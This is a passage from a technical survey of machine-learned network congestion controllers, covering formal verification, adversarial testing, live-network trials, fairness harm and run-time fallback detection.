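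|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in Ψ

A verifier finds α by binary search. Each policy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the quarter of the policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

This was the purpose of the experiment with 16 Aurora policies described earlier. Without running any of the policies on the new links, the method removed all nine that failed on links with small buffers, starting with the four worst, and was left with the one that performed best in simulation. When Amir, Maayan and colleagues replaced the verifier with a faster search that follows the neural network's gradients, the search often missed the largest disagreements and the method usually kept poor policies.

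The method depends on faults differing between copies. Faults caused by the random seed usually do differ, but faults caused by the training links may not. For example, if no copy trained on a path whose base RTT changed, all of them might mistake a longer base RTT for queueing delay and choose nearly the same wrong response.

### How Canopy certifies a decision

Checking a finished policy can reveal a fault but doesn't remove it. *Canopy* (EuroSys 2026, earlier version called C3) argues that yes-or-no verdicts are also a poor guide for training, because they don't indicate which changes would bring the policy closer to passing. Canopy therefore has the verifier score the policy during training.

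Its designers began with two faults in Orca. In the state described earlier, the policy kept cutting a window that CUBIC was trying to raise. The policy was also sensitive to noise. When the designers added random errors of up to 5% to the measured queueing delay, Orca's utilisation (the share of the link's capacity that it used) fell by as much as 18%. On some traces the noise improved Orca's results, which suggests that its decisions there were already poor.

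They wrote a property for each fault. The performance property has two parts:

- If queueing delay has been high in recent steps, the window must not rise.
- If queueing delay has been low in recent steps, the window must not fall.

On a scale from 0 to 1, high means at least 0.75 and low means at most 0.25. The robustness property allows measurement errors of up to 5% to change the window by no more than 1%. This is strict, because Orca multiplies CUBIC's window by 2²ᵃ, where a is the policy's output and ranges from −1 to 1. A 1% change in the window corresponds to a change of only 0.007 in a.

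To check a property, the verifier passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1, and suppose that its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1. The centre of the output range is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8

and the deviation uses the absolute values of the weights:

2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3

The output therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier applies the same rule to every neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the policy's output, and then applies Orca's window formula to both ends of that range. If the policy's output lies between −0.1 and 0.2 and CUBIC's window is 100 packets, the new window lies between 87 and 132 packets. The verifier certifies the decision if every window in that range satisfies the property.

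The ranges are safe but can be too wide, because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the input range into five equal pieces and treating each separately reduces this to −0.04 to 0.04. C3 used five pieces in training and 50 in its tests, where precision mattered more than speed.

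The verifier's score for each piece is the share of the output range that satisfies the property. In the window example, suppose that the previous window was 100 packets and the delay was low, so that the window must not fall. The part of the range from 100 to 132 is acceptable, and the score is

(132 − 100) / (132 − 87) ≈ 0.71

Training then maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and the verifier's score:

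(1 − λ) × R + λ × V

where R is Orca's reward for throughput and delay, V is the verifier's score and λ is 0.25 in the best version. The sum pushes the policy towards satisfying the property but does not guarantee that it will.

### What the certificates changed

C3 trained one controller for each of two properties and tested both controllers on 18 artificial capacity traces and four recorded ones. At each step, the verifier checked whether the controller satisfied the property on all 50 pieces of the input range. The C3 controller trained for robustness passed on 44–70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca.

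Noise would not necessarily have disrupted Orca on the other 95%, because a step fails if the calculated range is too wide, even when the true range is acceptable. C3 also trained with this calculation, so it may have learned weights that keep the calculated ranges narrow as well as more stable behaviour. The noise test is better evidence of a real difference. The same 5% errors reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18% and C3's by at most 2%.

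For the performance property, C3 passed on 50–66% of steps when delay was high and 62–71% when it was low, two to six times as often as Orca. With a buffer of one BDP, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's and its utilisation was slightly higher. With a buffer of five BDP, its delay was 29–78% lower, but on recorded traces it used 7.5% less of the capacity because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by another 42% and utilisation by about 10%.

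The training curves show that as Orca trained in the ordinary way, its reward rose and its verifier score fell. Longer training on the same links made the policy better on average but less likely to satisfy a basic rule about queues. Correcting this slowed training, with C3 completing 6.2 rounds per second compared with 29.6 for Orca.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate covers one decision, but performance depends on how thousands of decisions combine. For example, a policy could cancel every increase CUBIC makes and keep the window at 50 packets. Every decision would satisfy the performance property, because the window would never rise when delay is high or fall when delay is low. Yet on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 20 ms, this policy would send at only 30 Mbps for as long as the connection lasted. The ordinary reward discourages this in training, but the certificate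 does not rule it out.

The robustness property has a similar gap. It allows noise to change each window by 1%, and CUBIC continues from the changed value. If the errors all pushed the same way, 70 decisions could double the window:

1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2

Random errors would mostly cancel out, but an outdated minimum RTT causes an error that always points in the same direction.

Such an error also changes what the performance property requires. After a change to a longer route, the extra travel time looks like queueing delay, so the property forbids raising the window when the sender needs to raise it. Even a fully certified policy would have to stay slow, because verification can show that the policy satisfies the property, but the property assumes the measurement is right.

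The certificates also depend on the links on which the verifier computed them. C3's verifier checks every delay in the chosen range, but takes the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, from what the sender observes at that moment. A high pass rate on 22 traces therefore does not guarantee a high pass rate on a link with different throughput or loss.

Proving a property of a whole connection would require a model of how the link responds to each decision. C3 leaves out properties of decision sequences because any such model rests on strong assumptions about the network. The proofs about endless runs of Aurora avoid most of those assumptions by letting the link respond in any way within broad limits, but this makes their conclusions weaker. Even a correct proof that Aurora speeds up at least once in every few decisions would not show how much it speeds up or whether it ever fills the link.

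### CCLab's attack on the minimum RTT

The main evidence in favour of learned controllers comes from CCLab, mentioned earlier for falsifying the minimum RTT. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate adversary for each controller. The adversary observes the connection as it runs and chooses the next disturbance within set limits.

The first adversary's reward was the opposite of Orca's, and the results were hard to interpret. It increased delay for Orca and Canopy, but it made BBR and Vegas use less of the link while keeping queues shorter, which may be a reasonable trade rather than a failure. The final adversary is rewarded for lowering utilisation but penalised whenever queueing delay is below the controller's normal level, so a controller that loses throughput in this test does not get a shorter queue in return.

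The adversary could falsify the minimum RTT by up to 5% or 50%. Utilisation fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Controller | Errors up to 5%, artificial traces | Errors up to 50%, artificial traces | Errors up to 50%, recorded traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 0.9 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Canopy | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| BBR | 4.5 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Vegas | 0.1 | 10.6 | 11.5 |

The learned controllers lost less in both tests with large errors. This is expected because BBR and Vegas rely directly on the minimum RTT, while Orca and Canopy also use other measurements and a CUBIC layer that does not depend on the minimum RTT.

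Small errors raised Orca's 95th-percentile delay more than that of the other three controllers, an effect that utilisation does not show. With errors of up to 5%, Orca's 95th-percentile delay rose by about half, from 12.5 to 19 ms, although its average queueing delay hardly changed. BBR's 95th-percentile delay rose by 17%, and those of Canopy and Vegas rose by less than 3%.

### CCLab's attack on capacity

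In a second set of tests, Chen and colleagues left the measurements unaltered and let the adversary set the link's capacity, between 1 and 96 Mbps. When unconstrained, the adversary switched constantly between the two extremes, which would defeat any controller, so they limited the average change to 48 Mbps per step. This limit is still loose, because two capacities drawn at random from this range differ by about 32 Mbps on average.

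They built one adversarial trace against each of six controllers, then compared each controller's utilisation on the worst of the six traces with its utilisation on random traces under the same limit. The hand-designed controllers included Illinois, which responds to both loss and delay, and LP, which is meant for background transfers that give way to other traffic.

| Controller | Random traces | Worst adversarial trace | Fall in percentage points |
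|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| CUBIC | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 |

The learned controllers again lost the least. Their worst-case results were also better in absolute terms than those of the other controllers, although Illinois came close. LP lost a lot partly because it is designed to yield to other traffic. The adversary made capacity rise and fall in bursts, and each fall left a few more packets in the queue. After several bursts the delay crossed LP's threshold, so LP cut its window sharply even though there was no other traffic, and it had not recovered by the time the next burst ended.

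Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers owed their advantage to abrupt adjustments, not the smoother ones they had expected. On one adversarial trace, Orca's window changed about 36 times as much per step as CUBIC's and tracked the capacity closely, while CUBIC's followed it only loosely. The freedom to override CUBIC therefore lets Orca keep up with a link that changes quickly, but it also allows Orca to hold its window too low.

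This test also helps explain Orca's poor response in the Sussex experiments, which changed both the capacity and the base RTT. CCLab changed only the capacity, and Orca used over 95% of it on random traces. The set-ups differ in other ways, including path length, but the contrast suggests that changes in base RTT caused much of Orca's problem.

### Retraining on adversarial traces

Adversarial traces can also be used for training. Chen and colleagues trained Orca further, using adversarial traces for 20% of the links. On the trace built to harm the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7% and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 ms. On the ordinary artificial traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 ms.

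The outcome depended heavily on the share of adversarial traces:

| Adversarial share of training | Utilisation on random traces | Utilisation on the adversarial trace |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Orca) | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

With a share of 80%, the policy handled the adversarial trace well but used only a third of the capacity on random traces, a worse failure than the one retraining was meant to fix. A share of 10% made both results worse. There is no clear trend from 10% to 20% to 50%, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training, which also produced large differences between copies of Aurora. The loss of utilisation on random traces with the 20% share is also uncertain. It is either one percentage point or almost five, because Chen and colleagues give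 the utilisation as 94.7% in one place and 90.8% in another.

The gain was also measured on a trace built against the old policy. A new adversary trained against the retrained Orca might expose a different weakness.

### Why the findings differ

C3's noise test added errors to the queueing delay, one of the policy's direct inputs, while CCLab's falsified the minimum RTT. The C3 errors were probably smaller. On a path with a base RTT of 20 ms and a queueing delay of 4 ms, a 5% error in the queueing delay is 0.2 ms, but a 5% error in the minimum RTT is 1 ms, a quarter of the queueing delay. The size of the errors therefore can't explain why Orca did worse in C3's test.

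A more likely explanation is how each study summarised its results. C3's 18% is the largest loss observed, whereas CCLab's figures are averages over 14 artificial traces with three runs on each. An average loss of 0.9 points could come from a severe loss on one trace and none on the rest. The certificates apply at an even finer scale, to single decisions, so one uncertified decision counts against the controller whether or not it affects throughput. Orca can be unstable at many steps and still do well over a whole trace, because it soon makes another decision that can correct the previous one.

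CCLab's links were also favourable to the learned controllers. Every link had a fixed delay of 10 ms and a buffer of two BDP. According to the Canopy paper, both Orca and C3 trained with buffers of exactly two BDP, and C3's training included delays this short. Most of the capacities were also within C3's training range. The adversary made these otherwise familiar links change in a pattern the controllers had not seen in training. In the C3 paper's tests with a buffer of one BDP, Orca lost more packets and had longer delays than C3. CCLab included no random loss, competing flows or changes in base RTT, so it did not test the conditions in which Orca had failed elsewhere.

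Finally, CCLab measures how far each controller falls below its own normal performance. A controller that always used half the link would show no fall at all. Regret can give a different ranking, and Chen and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough comparison because they ran every controller on every adversarial trace. Each entry gives utilisation and queueing delay:

| Trace built against | Orca | Canopy | CUBIC | Illinois |
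|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 85.5%, 62 ms | 87.7%, 69 ms | 95.4%, 51 ms | 95.8%, 55 ms |
| CUBIC | 85.5%, 72 ms | 88.5%, 79 ms | 86.8%, 44 ms | 90.1%, 46 ms |
| Vegas | 90.9%, 18 ms | 84.8%, 20 ms | 75.7%, 15 ms | 80.3%, 16 ms |
| Canopy | 90.1%, 16 ms | 82.7%, 18 ms | 76.7%, 13 ms | 83.3%, 15 ms |

On the trace built against Orca, CUBIC, which Orca contains, used ten percentage points more of the link than Orca did, with a shorter queue. Much of Orca's poor performance on that trace was therefore avoidable. Even on the trace built against CUBIC, CUBIC used slightly more of the link than Orca and had a much shorter queue. On the traces built against Vegas and Canopy, however, Orca used 13 to 15 points more of the link than CUBIC, with about 3 ms more delay.

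The adversaries were rewarded as much for a trace that hurt every controller as for one that hurt only the target, so ten points is unlikely to be the largest gap between Orca and CUBIC. A search that rewards the gap itself (regret), like the one that found Sage 94% below BBR, makes a learned controller look worse. CCLab's comparison is still good evidence that learned controllers can cope with rapid changes in capacity better than hand-designed ones, at least on short paths with the buffers they trained on.

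## Tests on live networks and the difficulty of noticing a degraded controller

CCLab could run Orca and CUBIC on identical traces, but conditions on a live path never repeat exactly, so the same comparison takes far more data there. But live paths also include conditions that no experimenter thought to emulate.

### How far learned controllers have reached live traffic

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a pretrained policy setting sending rates for general Internet traffic. Such policies seem to have run on live paths mostly in short research trials, like those of Orca and Genet.

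*Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest commercial example, Compira Labs' six years of delivering video, game downloads and data for connected cars, at a rate of more than 200 million TikTok videos per server per day. The servers run a modified version of Vivace, which searches for better sending rates as it runs and has no trained policy. Every 10 to 20 minutes, a separate program in the cloud adjusts Vivace's settings, such as how heavily it penalises loss, for each group of destinations and learns which settings score best. If that program fails, the servers keep their last settings. The paper is a vendor's account of its own product. It suggests that learning during use can work on a very large scale, but it isn't evidence about policies trained beforehand.

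Data centres are an easier setting because one operator owns the senders and the links and knows the link capacities. Researchers have run a trained policy on Nvidia network cards in a live cluster, after converting its neural network into decision trees that run about 500 times faster. Other systems apply learning to a related decision and leave the sending rate to a hand-designed controller. *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to set the queue length at which data-centre switches start marking packets to warn of congestion. Oracle's bpftune, an open-source tuning tool for Linux, uses reinforcement learning to choose among existing congestion controllers.

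There also appears to be no public incident report of a learned controller failing quietly in live service. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such controllers have been in service and a quiet failure gives nobody an obvious reason to write a report.

### Pantheon and Indigo

*Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018), whose recordings Xia and colleagues used, tested more than a dozen controllers on live paths between computers on wired and cellular networks around the world. The controllers ran in turn over each path, typically ten times each, or three times on cellular paths. Their ranking depended on the path, the direction and the day. PCC reached at least 80% of the best throughput on a cellular path from Brazil to Colombia, but only 52% on one in California. Two days later, most controllers had lower throughput and more delay on the Brazilian path, so results for different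 controllers can't be compared if they were measured on different days.

The group also used Pantheon to build and test a learned controller, Indigo. They trained it by imitation on emulated links, where they knew the capacity and base RTT and could calculate the ideal congestion window, which is close to the BDP. While Indigo's neural network controlled the window on such a link, they labelled each situation it met with the action that would have brought the window closest to the ideal. They then trained the network on those labels and repeated the process until the network stopped changing.

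Twenty-four of Indigo's training links were simple, with capacities of 5 to 200 Mbps, unlimited buffers and no random loss. The rest imitated real Pantheon paths. To build each of these, a search adjusted the emulator's capacity, delay, buffer size, random loss and packet timing until a set of controllers performed much as they had on the real path. On average, the emulated throughput and delay were within 17% of the real values.

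On the live wired paths that the paper presents, Indigo had one of the best combinations of throughput and delay. A version trained only on the 24 simple links did no better on any path and worse on some. But some of the live paths probably resembled ones Indigo was trained on. One of the emulators imitated the Indian path on which Indigo later ran with three flows, and another imitated a wired path between California and Mexico, which Indigo later used in the opposite direction. The results are good evidence that a policy trained on an emulator can work on the path the emulator imitates, but weaker evidence that it can work on new paths. Yan and colleagues warned that Indigo "may have unknown failure modes".

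*DeepCC* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) later supported the warning with tests of Indigo on cellular and Wi-Fi links, though the paper was also promoting its own design. Indigo kept delay low on a link that suited its training and did worse on one that did not. Stanford's *Pantheon* had closed by then. Its website says that the project no longer maintains the code or runs new experiments, and its latest results date from April 2020.

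### Training on a network that does not wait

Many tools for reinforcement learning come from research on games, where the game can pause while the policy computes its next move. A network sender that pauses for even a few milliseconds loses throughput. Meta AI (2019), then part of Facebook, released mvfst-rl, a platform in which the sender keeps transmitting while the policy computes a new window in a separate thread. The window takes effect when it is ready, so training includes the delay that the policy would face in use. The platform used Facebook's implementation of the transport protocol QUIC, which would have made it easier to move a policy into production. Meta AI knew of no controller trained by reinforcement learning that had reached production, and hoped to test its own there. No public report of such a test appears to have followed.

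Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023), in *MARLIN*, went further and trained a policy on real equipment, though on a laboratory network rather than the public Internet. The network had two Wi-Fi access points, a router and background traffic from other machines. They limited the router to 250 KB/s (2 Mbps) and used software to add 100 ms of delay and 3% random loss.

MARLIN waits at least one RTT between decisions, so training each model for a million steps must have taken more than 27 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for Mbrice and Liu's simulated copy of Aurora.

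Galliera and colleagues then sent a 3 MB file 100 times with each of three models, and 100 times with CUBIC. They stopped any transfer that performed badly after 80 seconds and left it out of the average. The last column below counts each of those transfers as 80 seconds, which is the least it could have taken:

| Controller | Average of completed transfers | Stopped transfers | Average if stopped transfers count as 80 s |
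|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 45.0 s | 0 | 45.0 s |
| MARLIN, fixed background traffic | 46.1 s | 4 | 47.5 s |
| MARLIN, fixed background traffic and a penalty for delay | 50.3 s | 20 | 56.2 s |
| MARLIN, varied background traffic | 46.9 s | 2 | 47.6 s |

The bottleneck was the same as in training, even for the model that failed in a fifth of its transfers. Training on real hardware removes the mismatch between simulator and network that hurt Aurora at 1 ms, but it does not widen the range of training conditions, and it makes each new condition harder to add.

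The project's next paper, *Learning to Sail Dynamic Networks* (2023), acknowledged that controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including MARLIN, often generalise poorly. It returned to emulation, where many copies of a network can run in parallel. The new policy, trained for switching between a satellite link and a radio link, beat CUBIC at transferring files under those conditions.

### The Puffer trial

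The best field comparison of learned and simple rules concerns the choice of video quality rather than sending rate. It was run on Puffer, a free website where Stanford researchers stream live television. A video service stores each few seconds of video in several versions, and an algorithm chooses which to send next. A version that is too large may arrive late and stall the picture, while one that is too small looks worse than necessary. In the main trial, BBR set the sending rate for every stream.

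Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, assigned each session at random to one of five algorithms, without telling the viewer which. The trial covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video. Picture quality is a measure of how closely the video resembles the original, and higher is better:

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a neural network trained on Puffer's traffic to predict download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
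| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of recent throughput | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Follows a simple rule based on how much video the player has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead like MPC-HM, but more cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve had beaten BBA in its designers' tests. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than BBA's, and it stalled slightly less, but the difference in stalls was within the margin of error. Fugu was the only algorithm that consistently beat BBA on both measures.

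Yan and colleagues tested how much Fugu's performance depended on its training data by training another copy in emulation, using recorded broadband speeds, and assigning viewers to that copy as well. It performed far worse than the original Fugu and every other algorithm in the trial. Because both copies had the same design, the training environment must have caused the difference between them.

Pensieve improved when the group retrained it on more realistic data, throughput recorded from Puffer's own viewers, but it still performed significantly worse than BBA. Throughput recordings leave out changes in RTT, competing traffic and the effect of the algorithm's own choices on the network, so a policy trained on replayed recordings may not learn how the network responds.

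Yan and colleagues both designed Fugu and ran the trial. All the video came from one university server, and Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it aimed for a high bitrate and received no information about picture quality. The trial is good evidence that results from emulation may not carry over to real users, but it is only indirect evidence about congestion control, where a policy makes decisions every few milliseconds instead of every two seconds.

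Fugu was retrained every day, but copies up to 11 months old did just as well. A policy trained on varied live traffic does not necessarily go out of date quickly.

### How much data a comparison takes

Only 4% of Puffer's streams stalled, so a few bad connections could change an algorithm's average. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of streamed video to tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. This may be optimistic, because even with at least 2.5 years of video for each algorithm, the margin of error on the time stalled was ±13% to ±21%.

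Puffer averages 60 streams at once, so it collects two years of video in about 12 days. YouTube, which Puffer's researchers believe has more than 60 million streams at once, would need about a second. The shortage of data is therefore mainly a problem for academic studies. A large operator has enough data, but it still has to assign controllers at random and compare the right groups.

### Why a slow controller goes unnoticed

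When a learned controller delivers only 8 Mbps on a 100 Mbps path, the operator cannot tell from its records that the other 92 Mbps was available, because the sender never tried to use it. The operator could detect the gap by assigning a small random share of connections to CUBIC or BBR and comparing the two groups over the same destinations and hours. Random assignment would give the groups similar mixtures of good and bad paths, so a large difference in throughput would point to the controller.

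Detecting a degraded controller requires comparing it with a different one. Cohen and colleagues describe a cloud program that compares settings of Vivace with one another. If every setting did badly on some network, the program would choose the least bad one, and its comparisons would not show whether CUBIC would do better.

Loss and delay, the usual signs of trouble, would not reveal a controller that underuses its link. A sender that uses 8% of a link causes no queue and no congestion loss, so its connection looks healthier than one that fills the link. An operator could measure how long each sender had data waiting while the queue was empty and packets were getting through. Cohen and colleagues' servers already record most of the data for this check, including throughput, loss, RTT and the time during which the application had nothing to send, every second. An outdated minimum RTT would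 defeat the check by making an empty queue look full. New connections to the same destinations would start with a fresh minimum, however, and comparing the two minimums would expose the error.

Averages can hide even a severe failure if it affects few paths. On Puffer, connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Suppose a controller performs 90% worse on 1% of connections and normally on the rest, which lowers the average by 0.9%. The data needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so compared with Puffer's 15%, this would take

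(15 / 0.9)² ≈ 280 times as much

or more than nine years of Puffer's entire traffic. If the operator looked only at the affected connections, the difference would be 90%, and about a month would be enough. These figures assume that results vary as much in the small group as in the whole, but they show the value of comparing controllers separately by network, speed and RTT. The difficulty is knowing which groups to examine. Cohen and colleagues typically divide each server's traffic into only 8 to 20 groups of destinations, and one of those could easily contain a smaller group that is doing badly.

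Applications also compensate for a slow connection. Puffer's largest version of a video needs about 5.5 Mbps, so a fall from 100 to 8 Mbps would not affect the picture. If the rate fell to 3 Mbps, the player would switch to a smaller version and might never stall. The fall would be visible in the download time of each piece of video, relative to its size, before it was visible in the picture. For file transfers, retries can hide the problem if the records include only the successful attempt. The operator should measure from the first request and count abandoned attempts. In MARLIN's worst case, this adds six seconds to the average.

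Even when viewers notice stalls, a company that delivers video for someone else may receive figures on them only once a day, according to Cohen and colleagues. Their program therefore uses substitutes such as download speed, which are available immediately but may not reflect everything viewers experience.

### When other people's flows bear the cost

A controller can also perform well for its owner by taking capacity from other people's connections. The owner's records then show high throughput but not the harm, because the owner receives no data from the connections that slowed down. Randomly assigning connections to an aggressive controller or to CUBIC can make the results even more misleading. If the two share some bottlenecks, part of the aggressive controller's measured improvement is capacity taken from CUBIC.

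In Pantheon's field tests between Tokyo and Sydney, three PCC flows split the capacity 32 to 4 to 1, although PCC's designers had reported that it shared fairly. In field tests of MARLIN, the fastest transfer took 24.8 seconds, when using all the spare capacity would have taken 25. Galliera and colleagues note that this can happen when MARLIN slows the other traffic, and they had not included fairness in its training.

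To measure the damage, someone has to run the other flows with and without the new controller. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, define relative harm as

(alone − competing) / alone − (1 − N / (N + M))

where *alone* is the throughput of N existing flows without the newcomers, and *competing* is their throughput after M new flows join. The second part is the reduction to expect from equal sharing. A result above 0 means that the new flows took more than an equal share.

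An operator cannot calculate how its controller affects competing flows from its own traffic records, because they don't include those flows. It can run the test on a link where it controls both sides, such as a volunteer's home connection. In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose that companies do such tests routinely, much as they commission security audits. Their group had found that Mega, a file-sharing service, could leave competing applications with as little as 16% of their fair share, partly because it opened several connections for one file. A service can therefore do this kind of damage without a learned controller.

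### BBR had the same problem

Hand-designed controllers can also have faults that go unnoticed. BBR, which Google released in 2016, is widely used, yet its faults were slow to emerge. Google's internal tests showed it sharing a link fairly with one conventional flow. In one published test, BBR took 40% of the capacity and left 60% to CUBIC.

Other researchers repeated this test with 16 CUBIC flows. As Philip and colleagues recount, BBR still took 40%, which left each CUBIC flow with less than 4%. The two cases show why relative harm includes the number of flows. BBR reduces CUBIC's total throughput by 40% in both, so the results are

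0.40 − (1 − 1/2) = −0.10 with one CUBIC flow

0.40 − (1 − 16/17) ≈ 0.34 with 16

In the first result BBR takes less than its equal share of bandwidth, and in the second it takes almost seven times its equal share. Major content providers were already running BBR when researchers established this. Google then changed the design, and by 2025 all its sites used BBRv3. Ware and colleagues found that BBRv3 shares bandwidth with CUBIC much more fairly overall, but in some conditions no more fairly than the first version.

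BBR's history shows that a company with skilled engineers and vast amounts of traffic can miss a serious fault in a hand-designed controller, at least when the fault harms other companies' traffic. Every obstacle to monitoring described above also applies to CUBIC and BBR. A fault that slows the company's traffic should be easier to find, but only if the company compares controllers.

Learned controllers differ more from hand-written ones once someone suspects a fault. BBR's rules are short and public, and in 2019 researchers used them to build a mathematical model that explained why BBR's share of the bandwidth did not shrink as competing flows joined. Google could then change the rules responsible. A trained neural network has no separate rules to correct, and retraining it can spoil behaviour that was previously good, as happened with Orca.

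Searching for harmful conditions works for both learned and hand-designed controllers, because it only requires running them. Ware and colleagues' search tool, HarmGen, needed 300 experiments to find cases about as harmful as those from a systematic sweep of 3,500. But outsiders need access to the controller to run such a search. Google had put BBR into Linux, where anyone could test it. A company that kept its trained policy private would have to find the faults itself.

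## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back while running

Comparing controllers over weeks of traffic can reveal a weak policy, but when a flow meets unfamiliar conditions, the controller must respond within seconds. When Jay and colleagues introduced Aurora, they suggested detecting when the network differs greatly from the training conditions and then falling back to a conventional controller. They described this as a case of novelty detection, a standard machine learning problem in which a program learns what ordinary data look like and flags anything that doesn't fit. They did not build such a detector. Orca's built-in CUBIC is not this kind of fallback, because the learned policy can override it at any time.

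A detector that triggers the fallback when measurements look unfamiliar can replace a policy that is still doing better than the fallback, or miss a change in conditions. Aurora worked well at capacities far above those in its training, so a detector based on link speed would have replaced it with CUBIC where it was doing better than CUBIC. A detector can also miss a route change that raises the base RTT, because the sender may measure the same throughput and RTT as after a fall in capacity. If training included falls in capacity, those measurements look familiar and the detector does not trigger.

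### Three warning signals

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first systematic test of the idea. All three had worked on Aurora, but they tested fallback on video streaming. The learned policy was Pensieve and the fallback was BBA, the simple buffer-based rule that had already beaten Pensieve's picture quality in the Puffer trial. They compared three signals:

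- Unfamiliar inputs. The detector takes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements, and collects the latest 5 of these pairs (30 on artificial data). A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, then classifies the collection as inside or outside.
- Disagreement among policies. Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, each give a probability to every version of the next piece of video. The detector drops the two copies furthest from the average and measures how far apart the other three are.
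- Disagreement among value estimates. A value function predicts the total future reward from the current state. The detector compares five of these in the same way, all trained for a single policy.

For policies, the measure of disagreement is

U = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) × ln(pᵢ(a) / p̄(a))

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that copy i gives to action a, and p̄(a) is the average over the copies. If all three copies agree, U is 0. If there are two actions, and two copies give the first a probability of 0.9 while the third gives it 0.3, U is about 0.57.

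With the first signal, the system switches to BBA after three unfamiliar readings in a row. With the other two, it switches when the variance of the disagreement over the last five decisions stays above a threshold for a set number of decisions. This rule misses a large but steady disagreement, because its variance is zero.

The threshold must be low enough to catch real trouble but high enough to avoid needless switches. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar data. They used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Pairing each set for training with each set for testing gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

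On matched data, Pensieve always beat BBA, and the versions with a detector performed between the two, so the detectors reduced performance even when they weren't needed. On mismatched data, Pensieve usually did worse than BBA and sometimes worse than choosing at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst results there. Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the best average and worst-case results. Detecting disagreement among value estimates gave the best single result, because it sometimes kept Pensieve running on unfamiliar data that Pensieve could handle.

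Disagreement among policies did far worse than the other two, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies. The copies would then disagree even on familiar data, and the threshold would have to be set so high that it misses real trouble. Amir, Maayan and colleagues had more success using disagreement to select among Aurora policies, but they only had to rank the policies and needed no alarm threshold.

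These detectors would be harder to use in congestion control than in video streaming. The input check took about 0.5 ms per decision, the policy check 3 ms and the value check 4 ms, which is negligible when a decision covers four seconds of video. Sage decides every 10 ms, and its neural network already takes about 4 ms of that, so on similar hardware a value check would use up most of the remaining time.

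### ReGuard's search for the worst case

ReGuard, the tool that found Sage's weak spots, works mostly before the controller runs. It searches for scenarios where the policy does badly and a hand-designed rule does well, then turns the performance gap into corrections for use at run time. Genet also looks for such gaps, but uses them to choose training links.

The search covers the scenarios e that the operator considers realistic and tries to maximise the regret R(e), which is how far the policy falls short of the best reference controller. A separate learning program builds each scenario step by step. It observes the state of the connection and sets the link's capacity for the next interval, and in some set-ups also the loss and delay. It picks capacity on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1 to 2 Mbps is the same size as the step from 50 to 100. Its reward is the gap between Sage and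 the best of BBR, CUBIC and NewReno.

Hè and colleagues prove that the scenario ẽ returned by the search satisfies

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the search falls short of the largest gap it could have found, and δ is how far the practical reference falls short of the best reference in the worst scenario. Suppose the search returns a regret of 0.49, with ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The worst regret in the whole set is then between 0.49 and 0.64. The lower bound holds because a scenario with that regret exists. The upper bound depends on ε, and the proof assumes a value for ε without showing that the learning program achieves it, so a search that finds only low regret doesn't prove that a controller is safe.

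Hè and colleagues tested the policies Sage, Pensieve and Park, the last of which assigns jobs to servers. Average losses relative to what was achievable ranged from 43.5% for Park to 63.8% for Sage. Sage also lost 40.7% on scenarios drawn at random, so its weakness extends beyond a few carefully constructed cases. However, random draws over the whole allowed range are still harsher than most real links.

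### How Sage fails

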